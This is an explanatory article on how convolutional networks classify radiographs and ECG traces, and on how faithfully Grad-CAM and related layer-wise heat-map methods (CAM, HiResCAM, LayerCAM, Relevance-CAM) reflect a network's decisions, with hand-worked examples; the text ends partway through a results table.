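# Layer-wise explanations of convolutional networks compared with Grad-CAM

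## How a convolutional network reads an image or a heart trace, and what a heat map claims

A convolutional neural network is a model that sorts images or signals into classes. It passes the input through a stack of layers, each of which responds to small patterns in the output of the layer before. Researchers train these networks on labelled examples, such as chest X-rays paired with findings from radiologists' reports. The trained network gives a score for each disease but doesn't explain it. Researchers usually try to explain the score with a heat map, which lays colours over the scan or heart trace to mark the parts that mattered to the score. The most common kind is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation map), which usually works from the last convolutional layer. Other explanations use intermediate layers, and researchers use the term "layer-wise" for several quite different things.

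### From pixels to a class score

The basic operation is convolution, in which the network moves a filter, a short row or small square of weights, across the input. At each position, it multiplies each input value under the filter by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant. With the weights −1, 0, 1 and a constant of zero, the signal 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 gives 1, 3, 2, −2 at the filter's four possible positions. The result is positive where the signal rises and negative where it falls. The network then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero. The output, 1, 3, 2, 0, is called a feature map, and here it marks where the signal rises.

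On an image, the filter is a square, often 3 by 3, that moves across and down, so its feature map is a grid. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own feature map, or channel. Each filter in the next layer takes all of these channels as input, so a second layer can combine a rising slope and a falling slope into a peak, and deeper layers combine the results. Training adjusts the filters' weights until the network's scores fit the labels.

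The network shrinks its maps along the way. Pooling replaces each block of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. For example, taking the maximum of each pair turns 1, 3, 2, 0 into 3, 2. A stride greater than one also shrinks the map, because the filter skips positions as it moves. Smaller maps take less computation, and they let each filter in a later layer cover more of the original input.

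In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, on chest X-rays. Each X-ray enters as 320 by 320 pixels and leaves the last convolutional layer as a 10 by 10 grid with 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over the grid's 100 cells. A linear layer then computes a class score for each of 14 findings as a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages, using its own set of weights for each finding. This averaging step and linear layer together are called a global average pooling head. A class score, or logit, can be any number, and a fixed formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The network converts each finding's score separately because one chest can show several findings.

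Such scores are usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, two sick and three healthy patients make six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and if the sick patient scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues averaged 0.847 on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so a network with a high AUROC can still miss most cases if its users set the cut-off for a positive finding too high.

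### The same machinery on a heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage that changes over time. Each normal beat leaves the same sequence of shapes:

- The P wave is a small bump, produced when the upper chambers activate.
- The QRS complex is the sharp spike of the lower chambers activating. In adults it normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds.
- The ST segment is a nearly level stretch of about 80 milliseconds.
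- The T wave is a broader hump, produced as the lower chambers recover.

Cardiologists link diagnoses to particular parts of this sequence. A missing P wave is a sign of atrial fibrillation, and a raised or lowered ST segment can be a sign of a heart attack. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds, and a longer one means first-degree heart block. A standard recording has 12 leads, which are simultaneous views of the same beats from different directions. According to the Merck Manuals, the direction for each chest lead runs from a calculated point near the centre of the chest to the electrode on the skin.

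Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, trained a network on more than two million recordings from a Brazilian telehealth service to detect six abnormalities. Its filters slide only along time. The input has 4,096 time points sampled at 400 per second, which covers a little over ten seconds, and shorter recordings are padded with zeros. The 12 leads enter as 12 channels, much as red, green and blue do in a colour photograph. Each filter in the first layer spans 16 time points and sums over all 12 leads, so no feature map belongs to a single lead. A heat map drawn from a convolutional layer of this network can therefore mark a moment in the recording but cannot show which lead the sign appeared in.

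### What depth costs in resolution

A heat map has no more detail than the layer it comes from. When a network reduces a 320-pixel radiograph to a 10 by 10 grid, each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. In the heart-trace network of Ribeiro and colleagues, the first convolution keeps all 4,096 time points, and then each of four blocks, with two convolutions per block, shortens the signal by a factor of four. Each remaining point therefore stands for 256 of the original points, or 0.64 seconds at 400 points per second.

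| Output of | Cells | Width of one cell | Receptive field (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4,096 | 2.5 ms | 40 ms |
| Block 1 | 1,024 | 10 ms | 115 ms |
| Block 2 | 256 | 40 ms | 415 ms |
| Block 3 | 64 | 160 ms | 1.6 s |
| Block 4 | 16 | 640 ms | 6.4 s |

A QRS complex is two cells wide or slightly more after the second block, but fills less than a sixth of one cell after the fourth. At 75 beats a minute, a whole beat takes 800 milliseconds, so one cell of the last layer covers most of a beat, including the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. A heat map from that layer might single out one odd beat in a recording, but it cannot show which wave was odd.

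The coarse grid does not limit detection in the same way. The network found 26 of the 28 cases of first-degree heart block in its test set, although the condition can appear as a delay of only a few hundredths of a second. The channel values still carry this information after the grid has become too coarse to locate it, so a coarse heat map is not evidence that the network failed to use fine detail.

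Software stretches the small map to the size of the input and fills in the values between cells, so viewers rarely see the cells themselves. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), on a disorder in which an extra pathway carries current between the heart's chambers, describes this step for heart traces. The stretched map looks smoother but contains no more information than the cells, and it can mislead where a signal changes abruptly. Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, found that at such points the map showed an average of the values on either side.

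The last column of the table holds a separate complication. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the input that can influence it, and it is usually much wider than the cell. Suppose two layers each have filters of length 3 and a stride of 2. A cell in the second layer depends on three cells of the first, and those three together draw on seven input points, while neighbouring cells in the second layer sit only four input points apart. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a network with a single path from input to output:

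r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (product of the strides of all layers before l)

Here kₗ is the filter length in layer l, and the sum runs over all layers. Each stride multiplies the reach of the layers after it, so the receptive field grows quickly with depth. For ResNet-50, a common image network, Araujo and colleagues compute a receptive field 483 pixels wide, with cells spaced 32 pixels apart. On a 384-pixel scan, a cell near the middle can draw on every pixel. Each cell in the last layer of the heart-trace network draws on at least 6.4 seconds of signal, ten times the cell's own width.

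According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence within that region approaches a bell curve that peaks at the centre, and only a fraction of the region has much influence. A hot cell therefore probably reflects the input beneath it, but the heat map alone cannot rule out a cause some distance away.

### The gradient, and three meanings of "layer-wise"

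The gradient of a class score is the rate at which the score changes when one number inside the network changes slightly and the other numbers in the same layer stay fixed. If the gradient for a cell is 2, raising that cell's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. A negative gradient means raising the value lowers the score. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every cell in every layer and for every input pixel. The gradient describes only small changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole region.

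Grad-CAM uses these gradients to weight each feature map by its importance to a class, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layers because they expected the best compromise there between complex features and spatial detail. The method can also be applied to earlier layers, where it gives a finer grid. A class map computed at a chosen layer is one thing people mean by a layer-wise explanation. In the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, however, the maps became much worse at distinguishing classes towards the shallow layers.

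Other layer-wise explanations don't use the class score. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) takes the activations (the numbers in the feature maps) from three late blocks of a heart-trace network and groups time points with similar values. Colouring the trace by group shows which stretches of the heartbeat the network represents alike. A stretch can therefore stand out in the picture even if it has little effect on the diagnosis.

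In layer-wise relevance propagation, "layer-wise" refers to how the method works back through the network. It starts with the class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it at each step among the units that produced it, until every pixel or time point has a share. The result is usually one map at the full resolution of the input. For a heart trace, the method can assign separate values to separate leads, which a map taken from a convolutional layer cannot do.

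| Explanation | Refers to a class | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | Yes | Where are the network's most complex features that favour this class? |
| Class map at an earlier layer | Yes | Where are the simpler features, at this depth, that favour this class? |
| Description of activations | No | Which parts of the input does this layer represent alike, and which differently? |
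| Relevance propagation | Yes | How much of this class score falls to each pixel or time point? |

### Faithful and plausible

A heat map for a class is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others to one decision. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* that such a map gives no information on how the marked regions contributed. In atrial fibrillation, for example, the sign is a missing P wave. Frick and colleagues defined the right answer for such a trace as the stretch where the P wave would have been. A perfect map would highlight that stretch, but the reader would still have to work out that the clue was the missing wave.

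A heat map can look right without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets the demanding standard that a heat map should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

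An expert cannot tell whether a heat map is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. By the same reasoning, agreement with a radiologist's outline measures a heat map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. If a network relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, a faithful heat map should highlight that mark, even if that looks wrong to a doctor.

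Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both properties on brain scans. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of tumour apart, once in the ordinary way and once with an added training objective that favoured consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the hottest point fell inside the radiologists' tumour outline in 36% of scans, up from 27%. They also ran three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. One improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. These results show that better overlap with the tumour is poor evidence of a more faithful map, but they cannot show that faithfulness stayed constant, because each depends on how the test alters the image and the experiment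 used a single random seed. Earlier researchers had also predicted the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scans outside the tumour, so heat outside the outline could accurately reflect what the network used.

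## Grad-CAM computed by hand on a small network

Nobody can tell by eye whether a heat map is faithful, but on a very small network anyone can work out the right answer by hand. On a single feature map of four cells, Grad-CAM either gives the exact contribution of every cell or puts the most heat on the one cell that lowered the score, depending on the layer that follows the map.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

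Grad-CAM grew out of an older method, the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced for networks with a global average pooling head. CAM multiplies every feature map of the last convolutional layer by its weight for one class and adds up the results cell by cell:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and wₖ is the weight of that map for the class being explained. The sum runs over all feature maps, so M has one number per cell.

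Many networks have no such weights. VGG-16, an older image network, passes its last feature maps through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add a pooling head and train the network further. In most of the networks they rebuilt this way, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points.

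Grad-CAM needs no rebuilding, because it takes its weights from gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network (the forward pass) and keep the class score s and the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Run backwards from the score to get its gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradient over the N cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j).
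4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results: Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j).
5. Apply a ReLU.
6. Stretch the grid to the size of the image (upsampling).

Much of the original evidence for Grad-CAM came from locating objects. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a localization contest in which a method must name the object and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each map with at least 15% of the maximum heat and drew the box around the largest connected piece. With one guess per photograph, Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 failed in 56.5% of cases and CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16 in 57.2%. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better, failing in 45.1% of cases against 46.4% for Grad-CAM. The original network named the wrong object in 30.4% of photographs and the rebuilt one in 33.4%, so Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM without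 the loss in classification accuracy.

A good box shows that the heat lies on the object, which makes the heat map plausible. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with the heat maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was low for both methods, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM.

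### A network with one weight per cell

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a network produces one feature map with the values 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row. The network has no pooling head, and its final layer gives each cell its own weight, −1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. The bias (the constant that the layer adds) is 0. The class score is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 6.

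Raising a cell by a small amount changes the score by that amount times the cell's weight, so the gradient at each cell is its weight. The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average, which leaves it unchanged, and the ReLU has no effect because the map has no negative values.

| Cell | Activation | Weight (= gradient) | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation |
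|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The top-left cell is the hottest, but it is the only one that lowers the score. Setting it to zero would raise the score from 6 to 10, while setting the cooler bottom-right cell to zero would drop it from 6 to −3.

The fault lies in the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that once a feature map has a single weight, it can enter the sum only in its original pattern or with all its signs reversed. Any differences between cells in the gradient are gone. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up the feature maps:

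H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

For the small network, this gives the grid in the last column of the table, with −4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 9 in the bottom row. These values add up to the score of 6. HiResCAM stands for high-resolution class activation mapping, but its grid has the same number of cells as Grad-CAM's.

The four-cell example proves that Grad-CAM can point to the wrong place, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in real networks. A real network has hundreds of feature maps in its last layer, and the errors from averaging can cancel or add up across them.

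### The same feature map with a pooling head

Suppose the feature map stays the same, but the final layer is replaced with a global average pooling head of weight 4. The average of 4, 1, 0 and 3 is 2, so the score is 8. Raising any one cell by 1 raises the average by a quarter and the score by 1, so the gradient is 1 in every cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which leaves them unchanged because they are equal, so it gives the same map as HiResCAM. The map has 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row, and its cells add up to the score of 8.

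The network with one weight per cell has the same Grad-CAM map. The top-left cell contributes the most under the pooling head, half of the score, but it lowers the class score when each cell has its own weight. A reader who has only the heat map can't tell these cases apart without knowing the network's final layers.

CAM on the pooling network multiplies the feature map by the weight itself and gives 16 and 4 above 0 and 12, four times the Grad-CAM values. The factor of four is the number of cells, and it disappears when software rescales the map for display. The cells of the CAM add up to 32, which is 4 × 8, and the same relation holds for every network with this kind of head. The class score is

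s = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

where b is the bias. Sums can run in any order, so the sum over feature maps can move inside the sum over cells, where it becomes the CAM:

s − b = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j)

Multiplying both sides by N gives the identity:

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = N × (s − b)

The sum of the CAM over all cells equals the number of cells times the difference between the score and the bias. If the small pooling network had a bias of 2, its score would be 10 and its map would stay the same. Draelos and Carin see no problem in leaving the bias out of the map, since it is the same for every image and so can't explain anything about a particular one. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and wrote the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, so their map adds up to the score.

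Chapagai and colleagues checked the equivalence on eight radiographs, using their chest X-ray network. They multiplied the gradient-based Grad-CAM map by 100, the number of cells in the network's last grid, and compared it with the CAM. The largest difference was about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25. They describe the CAM as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already sums up, which matters to anyone who hopes to detect wrong decisions from the map.

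### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that the small example generalizes. If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values at its last convolutional layer are the terms that the network adds up, along with a bias, to get the class score, so a cell's sign shows whether it raised or lowered the score. The proof covers networks with a pooling head, such as the usual ResNets and DenseNets, where HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM agree. It doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or maps from earlier layers.

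Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on networks where its heat maps differ from HiResCAM's. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, ended each in one fully connected layer without pooling, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They then calculated the distance between each heat map and the true contributions of the cells. The average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet. For HiResCAM it was always zero, which follows from the proof, so the experiment is not a separate test of HiResCAM.

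Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Draelos and Carin divided the area shared by the heat map and the object by the total area covered by either. Across all images, this ratio averaged 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM with the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% with the DenseNet. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of ResNet maps, without naming the methods, and collected 3,750 answers about size, shape and focus. The workers more often picked the Grad-CAM map as smoother or rounder for all 20 kinds of object, and as more focused on the object for 18 of them. For sofas, 80% of the answers on focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

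So the less faithful map usually looked better. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads heat from the part of the object that the network used to the rest of it, which helps with outlining the object. The same spreading can mislead in medicine. They show two chest CT scans in which a network reported a lung abnormality. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

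*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) offers an argument for averaging. It analyses both methods with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among players according to what each one adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. If the cells are the players and a linear approximation replaces the rest of the network, each cell's Shapley value is its HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM's division is not fair in this sense, but Cai argues that it keeps more of the feature maps, which preserve the layout of the image and may be more dependable than gradients, which can be noisy or close to zero in a deep network.

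This defence has some merit when many layers lie between the feature maps and the score, but it doesn't apply to a network that ends in one linear layer, because the gradients there are the trained weights and contain no noise to average away.

### Heat where the image cannot affect the score

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the methods on a network in which part of every image had no influence on the score. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the next layer, they fixed every weight attached to the lowest nine rows of cells at zero. The upper five rows have receptive fields that reach well below their own position, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the score.

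After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

Each test image contained two animals of the same kind, one in the upper part and one in the dead strip at the bottom. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 of the images by splicing ImageNet photographs and generated another 100 with DALL·E 3. The convolutional layers respond to both animals in the same way, because the strip is blocked only after these layers. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so a feature that supports the class in the upper part also produces heat in the strip.

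To measure this heat, they took the square root of the summed squares inside the strip, divided it by the same quantity for the whole map, and multiplied by 100. On this scale, a uniform map would score 49. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the spliced images and 21.6 on the generated ones, with large differences between images. Of the eight methods they tested, only HiResCAM scored zero, and the other seven averaged between 18.5 and 55.8.

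HiResCAM scores zero here because the gradient is zero in the blocked cells. Its general guarantee doesn't apply, since this network has several fully connected layers. HiResCAM's own error is that its stretched map is blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only 24% had no influence on the score. More than a third of the image could therefore change the score but never show any heat.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, random weights and the lower half blocked. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive for every cell whose patch of the image isn't completely black, including cells in the blocked half. This is partly because the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive when the weights are random, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive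 average. Since the result is about an average, a particular network may still show no heat in some blocked cells. The theorem concerns untrained networks, so the evidence on trained ones comes from the experiment.

### What the ReLU and upsampling hide

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the class, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. In their tests with a single crop of each photograph, the ReLU reduced localization error from 75.0% to 59.7%.

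The ReLU removes evidence against the class. In the network with one weight per cell, the HiResCAM values are −4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 9 in the bottom row. The ReLU changes the −4 to 0, so the top-left cell, which lowers the score by 4, looks the same as the bottom-left cell, which contributes nothing. The values then add up to 10, while the score is 6. The identity for pooling heads likewise holds only before the ReLU.

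Averaging the weights and then applying the ReLU can leave a Grad-CAM map blank. If the same feature map has weights 2 and −3 in the top row and −6 and 3 in the bottom row, the score is 8 − 3 + 0 + 9 = 14. But the average weight is −1, so Grad-CAM makes every active cell negative and the ReLU sets them all to zero. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes this mechanism, in which a negative average reverses the whole feature map and the strongest activation becomes the most negative value. With a pooling head, the map can be blank only if the score is no higher than the bias.

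Software then usually divides the map by its largest value, so that the maximum is 1. A map that peaks at 9 and one that peaks at 0.09 can look identical on screen, so the colours don't show how much evidence there was.

The zero point of the map can be arbitrary too. Many image networks convert their scores with a softmax, a formula that makes the probabilities of competing classes add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every class score leaves these probabilities unchanged, as Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) note in *Attribution Through the Decoder*. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) applies this to CAM. Suppose the map for one class has −2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 5 in the bottom row. After the ReLU and rescaling, the rows become 0 and 0, and 0.2 and 1. Adding 3 to every cell of every class's map changes none of the probabilities, but the displayed rows become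 0.125 and 0.375, and 0.5 and 1. A cold cell is therefore weak evidence that the network was insensitive to that part of the image. This ambiguity doesn't affect chest X-ray networks that convert each finding's score separately, because adding a constant to those scores would change the probabilities.

Upsampling hides the grid of the four-cell Grad-CAM map. Bilinear interpolation gives the centre of the picture the average of the four cells, 2, which is half the peak value. Grad-CAM computed no value at that point, so the 2 comes only from the interpolation.

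Wide receptive fields add to the problem. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that under ordinary interpolation only adjacent cells affect a pixel's heat, although the pixel may have influenced cells farther away. It proposes spreading each cell's value over the region the cell responds to, weighted by a bell curve. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the worst case, in which the pixel responsible for a prediction gets no heat. The blank area in the HiResCAM maps of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows how this can happen.

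### When Grad-CAM is exact

Grad-CAM gives the exact contribution of each cell if two conditions hold. The class score must be a weighted sum of the cells in the chosen layer, plus a constant, and all cells of the same feature map must have the same weight. A pooling head meets both conditions. HiResCAM gives exact contributions whenever the first condition holds.

| How the network ends | Layer of the map | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | HiResCAM before the ReLU |
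|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | Last | Exact | Exact |
| One linear layer with a weight for each cell | Last | Exact only if the weights within each feature map are equal | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers | Last | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Any of these | Earlier | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"Last" here means the feature maps that go directly into the head. Many networks apply a ReLU just before pooling, and software that uses the layer before this ReLU gets different gradients, which are zero wherever the ReLU outputs zero. The gradients therefore vary within a feature map, and Grad-CAM is no longer exact even though the network has a pooling head.

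Without a guarantee, the map may still be close to the truth, but we can't tell from the formula how close. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing everything after the last feature maps with a layer that computes one map per class, then averaging each map to get the class score. In a network that already had a pooling head, this only reorders the arithmetic, but it allows training to penalize unnecessary high values in the maps. In VGG-16, it replaces the fully connected layers and makes the class map exact.

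The change caused little loss of accuracy in their tests. VGG-16's AUROC for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs was 0.938 before the change and 0.938 or 0.942 after it, depending on the penalty. The map still has only 16 by 16 cells for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

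## One photograph explained at several depths of the same network

At earlier layers, Grad-CAM's maps have finer grids but separate classes less well. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this on a photograph of a cat and a dog. In VGG-16 and in AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the map for "tiger cat" marked the cat less accurately the shallower the layer. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map still marked the right animal throughout the last group of blocks, but not in earlier groups, which have larger grids. Results were similar for ResNets with 18 and 50 layers.

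Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the small receptive fields of shallow layers, which respond to local features that matter mainly as input to the next layers. If that is the whole explanation, a shallow layer cannot distinguish a cat from a dog, and no formula could produce a good class map at that layer. Alternatively, the layer may hold useful information that Grad-CAM loses.

### What Grad-CAM loses at a shallow layer

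Both explanations have some support. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers on the activations of individual layers in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Accuracy generally rose with depth, so shallow layers hold less class information, at least in a form a linear classifier can use. But Rebuffi and colleagues also trace the poor maps to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map.

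Suppose one channel of a shallow layer detects edges and has the value 3 on both the cat and the dog. The gradient of the cat score is 2 on the cat and −1 on the dog. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both animals a value of 1.5. HiResCAM multiplies the value in each cell by that cell's gradient, which gives 6 on the cat and −3 on the dog.

In this example, the activations are the same on both animals, and only the gradients differ, because later layers treat the two locations differently. Any class map at a shallow layer combines that layer's activations with information passed back from later layers, so a good map doesn't prove that the shallow layer recognizes the class.

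Rebuffi and colleagues measured the loss with the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the hottest point of a map falls on the right object or within 15 pixels of it. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored lower at every earlier layer than at the last. At most of the earlier layers, it also scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the photograph. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each cell lost less accuracy at the earlier layers.

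Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, attribute the problem to the gradients themselves. Each ReLU switches its unit's gradient on or off, so the gradient can jump when the input changes slightly, and in a deep network these jumps make it noisy. For a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, a few channels of ResNet-50 had large Grad-CAM weights at the last layer. One group of blocks earlier in the network, the weights were noisy and much more even, and the three channels with the largest weights did not pick out the fish. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that noisy gradients can make Grad-CAM fail even if averaging does no harm.

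### LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, wanted reliable maps from several layers, so that they could combine rough locations from deep layers with fine detail from shallow ones. LayerCAM keeps the gradient of each cell and sets negative gradients to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j) )

This is the HiResCAM formula with a ReLU around the gradient and another around the sum. In the edge detector example, it gives 6 on the cat and 0 on the dog.

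The inner ReLU also discards evidence against the class before LayerCAM sums the channels. If two channels both have the value 3 in some cell, with gradients of 2 and −2, their contributions cancel and HiResCAM gives 0, while LayerCAM keeps only the positive contribution and gives 6. A cell can therefore be highlighted even when changing both channels by the same small amount would leave the score unchanged.

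### Relevance-CAM replaces the gradients

In the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit divides its relevance, meaning its share of the class score, among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to it. An input's contribution is its activation times the connecting weight. The z-plus rule, a common variant, counts only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢ w⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕ w⁺ₕⱼ ) × Rⱼ

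Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, and w⁺ᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j, or zero if that weight is negative. Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j distributes among its inputs, and the sum over h runs over all of those inputs.

In this example, three inputs A, B and C have activations 2, 1 and 3. They feed a unit P with weights 1, 2 and −1, and a unit Q with weights 0, 1 and 1. P has a relevance of 6 and Q has a relevance of 4.

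| Input | Contribution to P | Relevance from P | Contribution to Q | Relevance from Q | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The inputs receive 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which equals the 6 + 4 of the units above, so the step conserves the total. The basic rule also conserves it, but divides P's contributions by their sum of 1 and passes back 12, 12 and −18. The z-plus rule avoids these large values of opposite sign, but it gives C no share for lowering P, whereas the basic rule gives it the −18.

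Relevance-CAM uses LRP only to find one weight per channel. Lee and colleagues pass relevance back to the chosen layer with the z-plus rule, add it up over each feature map, and use the totals in place of Grad-CAM's average gradients:

M(i, j) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j), with αₖ = Σₓᵧ Rₖ(x, y)

The method corrects where the weights come from but doesn't solve the averaging problem, because it still gives every cell of a feature map the same weight.

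Lee and colleagues also change the starting values, because ordinary LRP gives similar maps for different classes. They start the target class at its score and divide the negative of that score equally among all other classes. With 1,000 classes and a score of 20, each of the others starts at about −0.02. The starting values add up to zero, and a rule that conserves the total keeps the sum at zero, so the resulting channel weights cannot add up to the class score, although Lee and colleagues interpret them as contributions to it. The weights measure evidence for the target class relative to evidence for the rest.

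### The same photographs with half their pixels

To test the maps, Lee and colleagues drew 2,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and used those that the network classified correctly. They kept the half of each image that the map ranked highest, masked the rest, and ran the network again. If Y is the probability of the class for the full image and O the probability for the masked one, the two measures over N images are:

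Average Drop = (100/N) × Σ max(0, Y − O)/Y

Average Increase = (100/N) × (number of images with O > Y)

If masking lowers the network's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 on another, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the Average Drop is 12.5% and the Average Increase is 50%. A good map should give a low drop and a high increase. Masked images look unlike the training data, so both measures also depend on how the mask itself affects the network's output.

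Lee and colleagues included Score-CAM for comparison, which uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and computes the channel weights from the resulting scores. "Layer 2" and "layer 4" are the second and last of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks.

| Network and layer | Measure (%) | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
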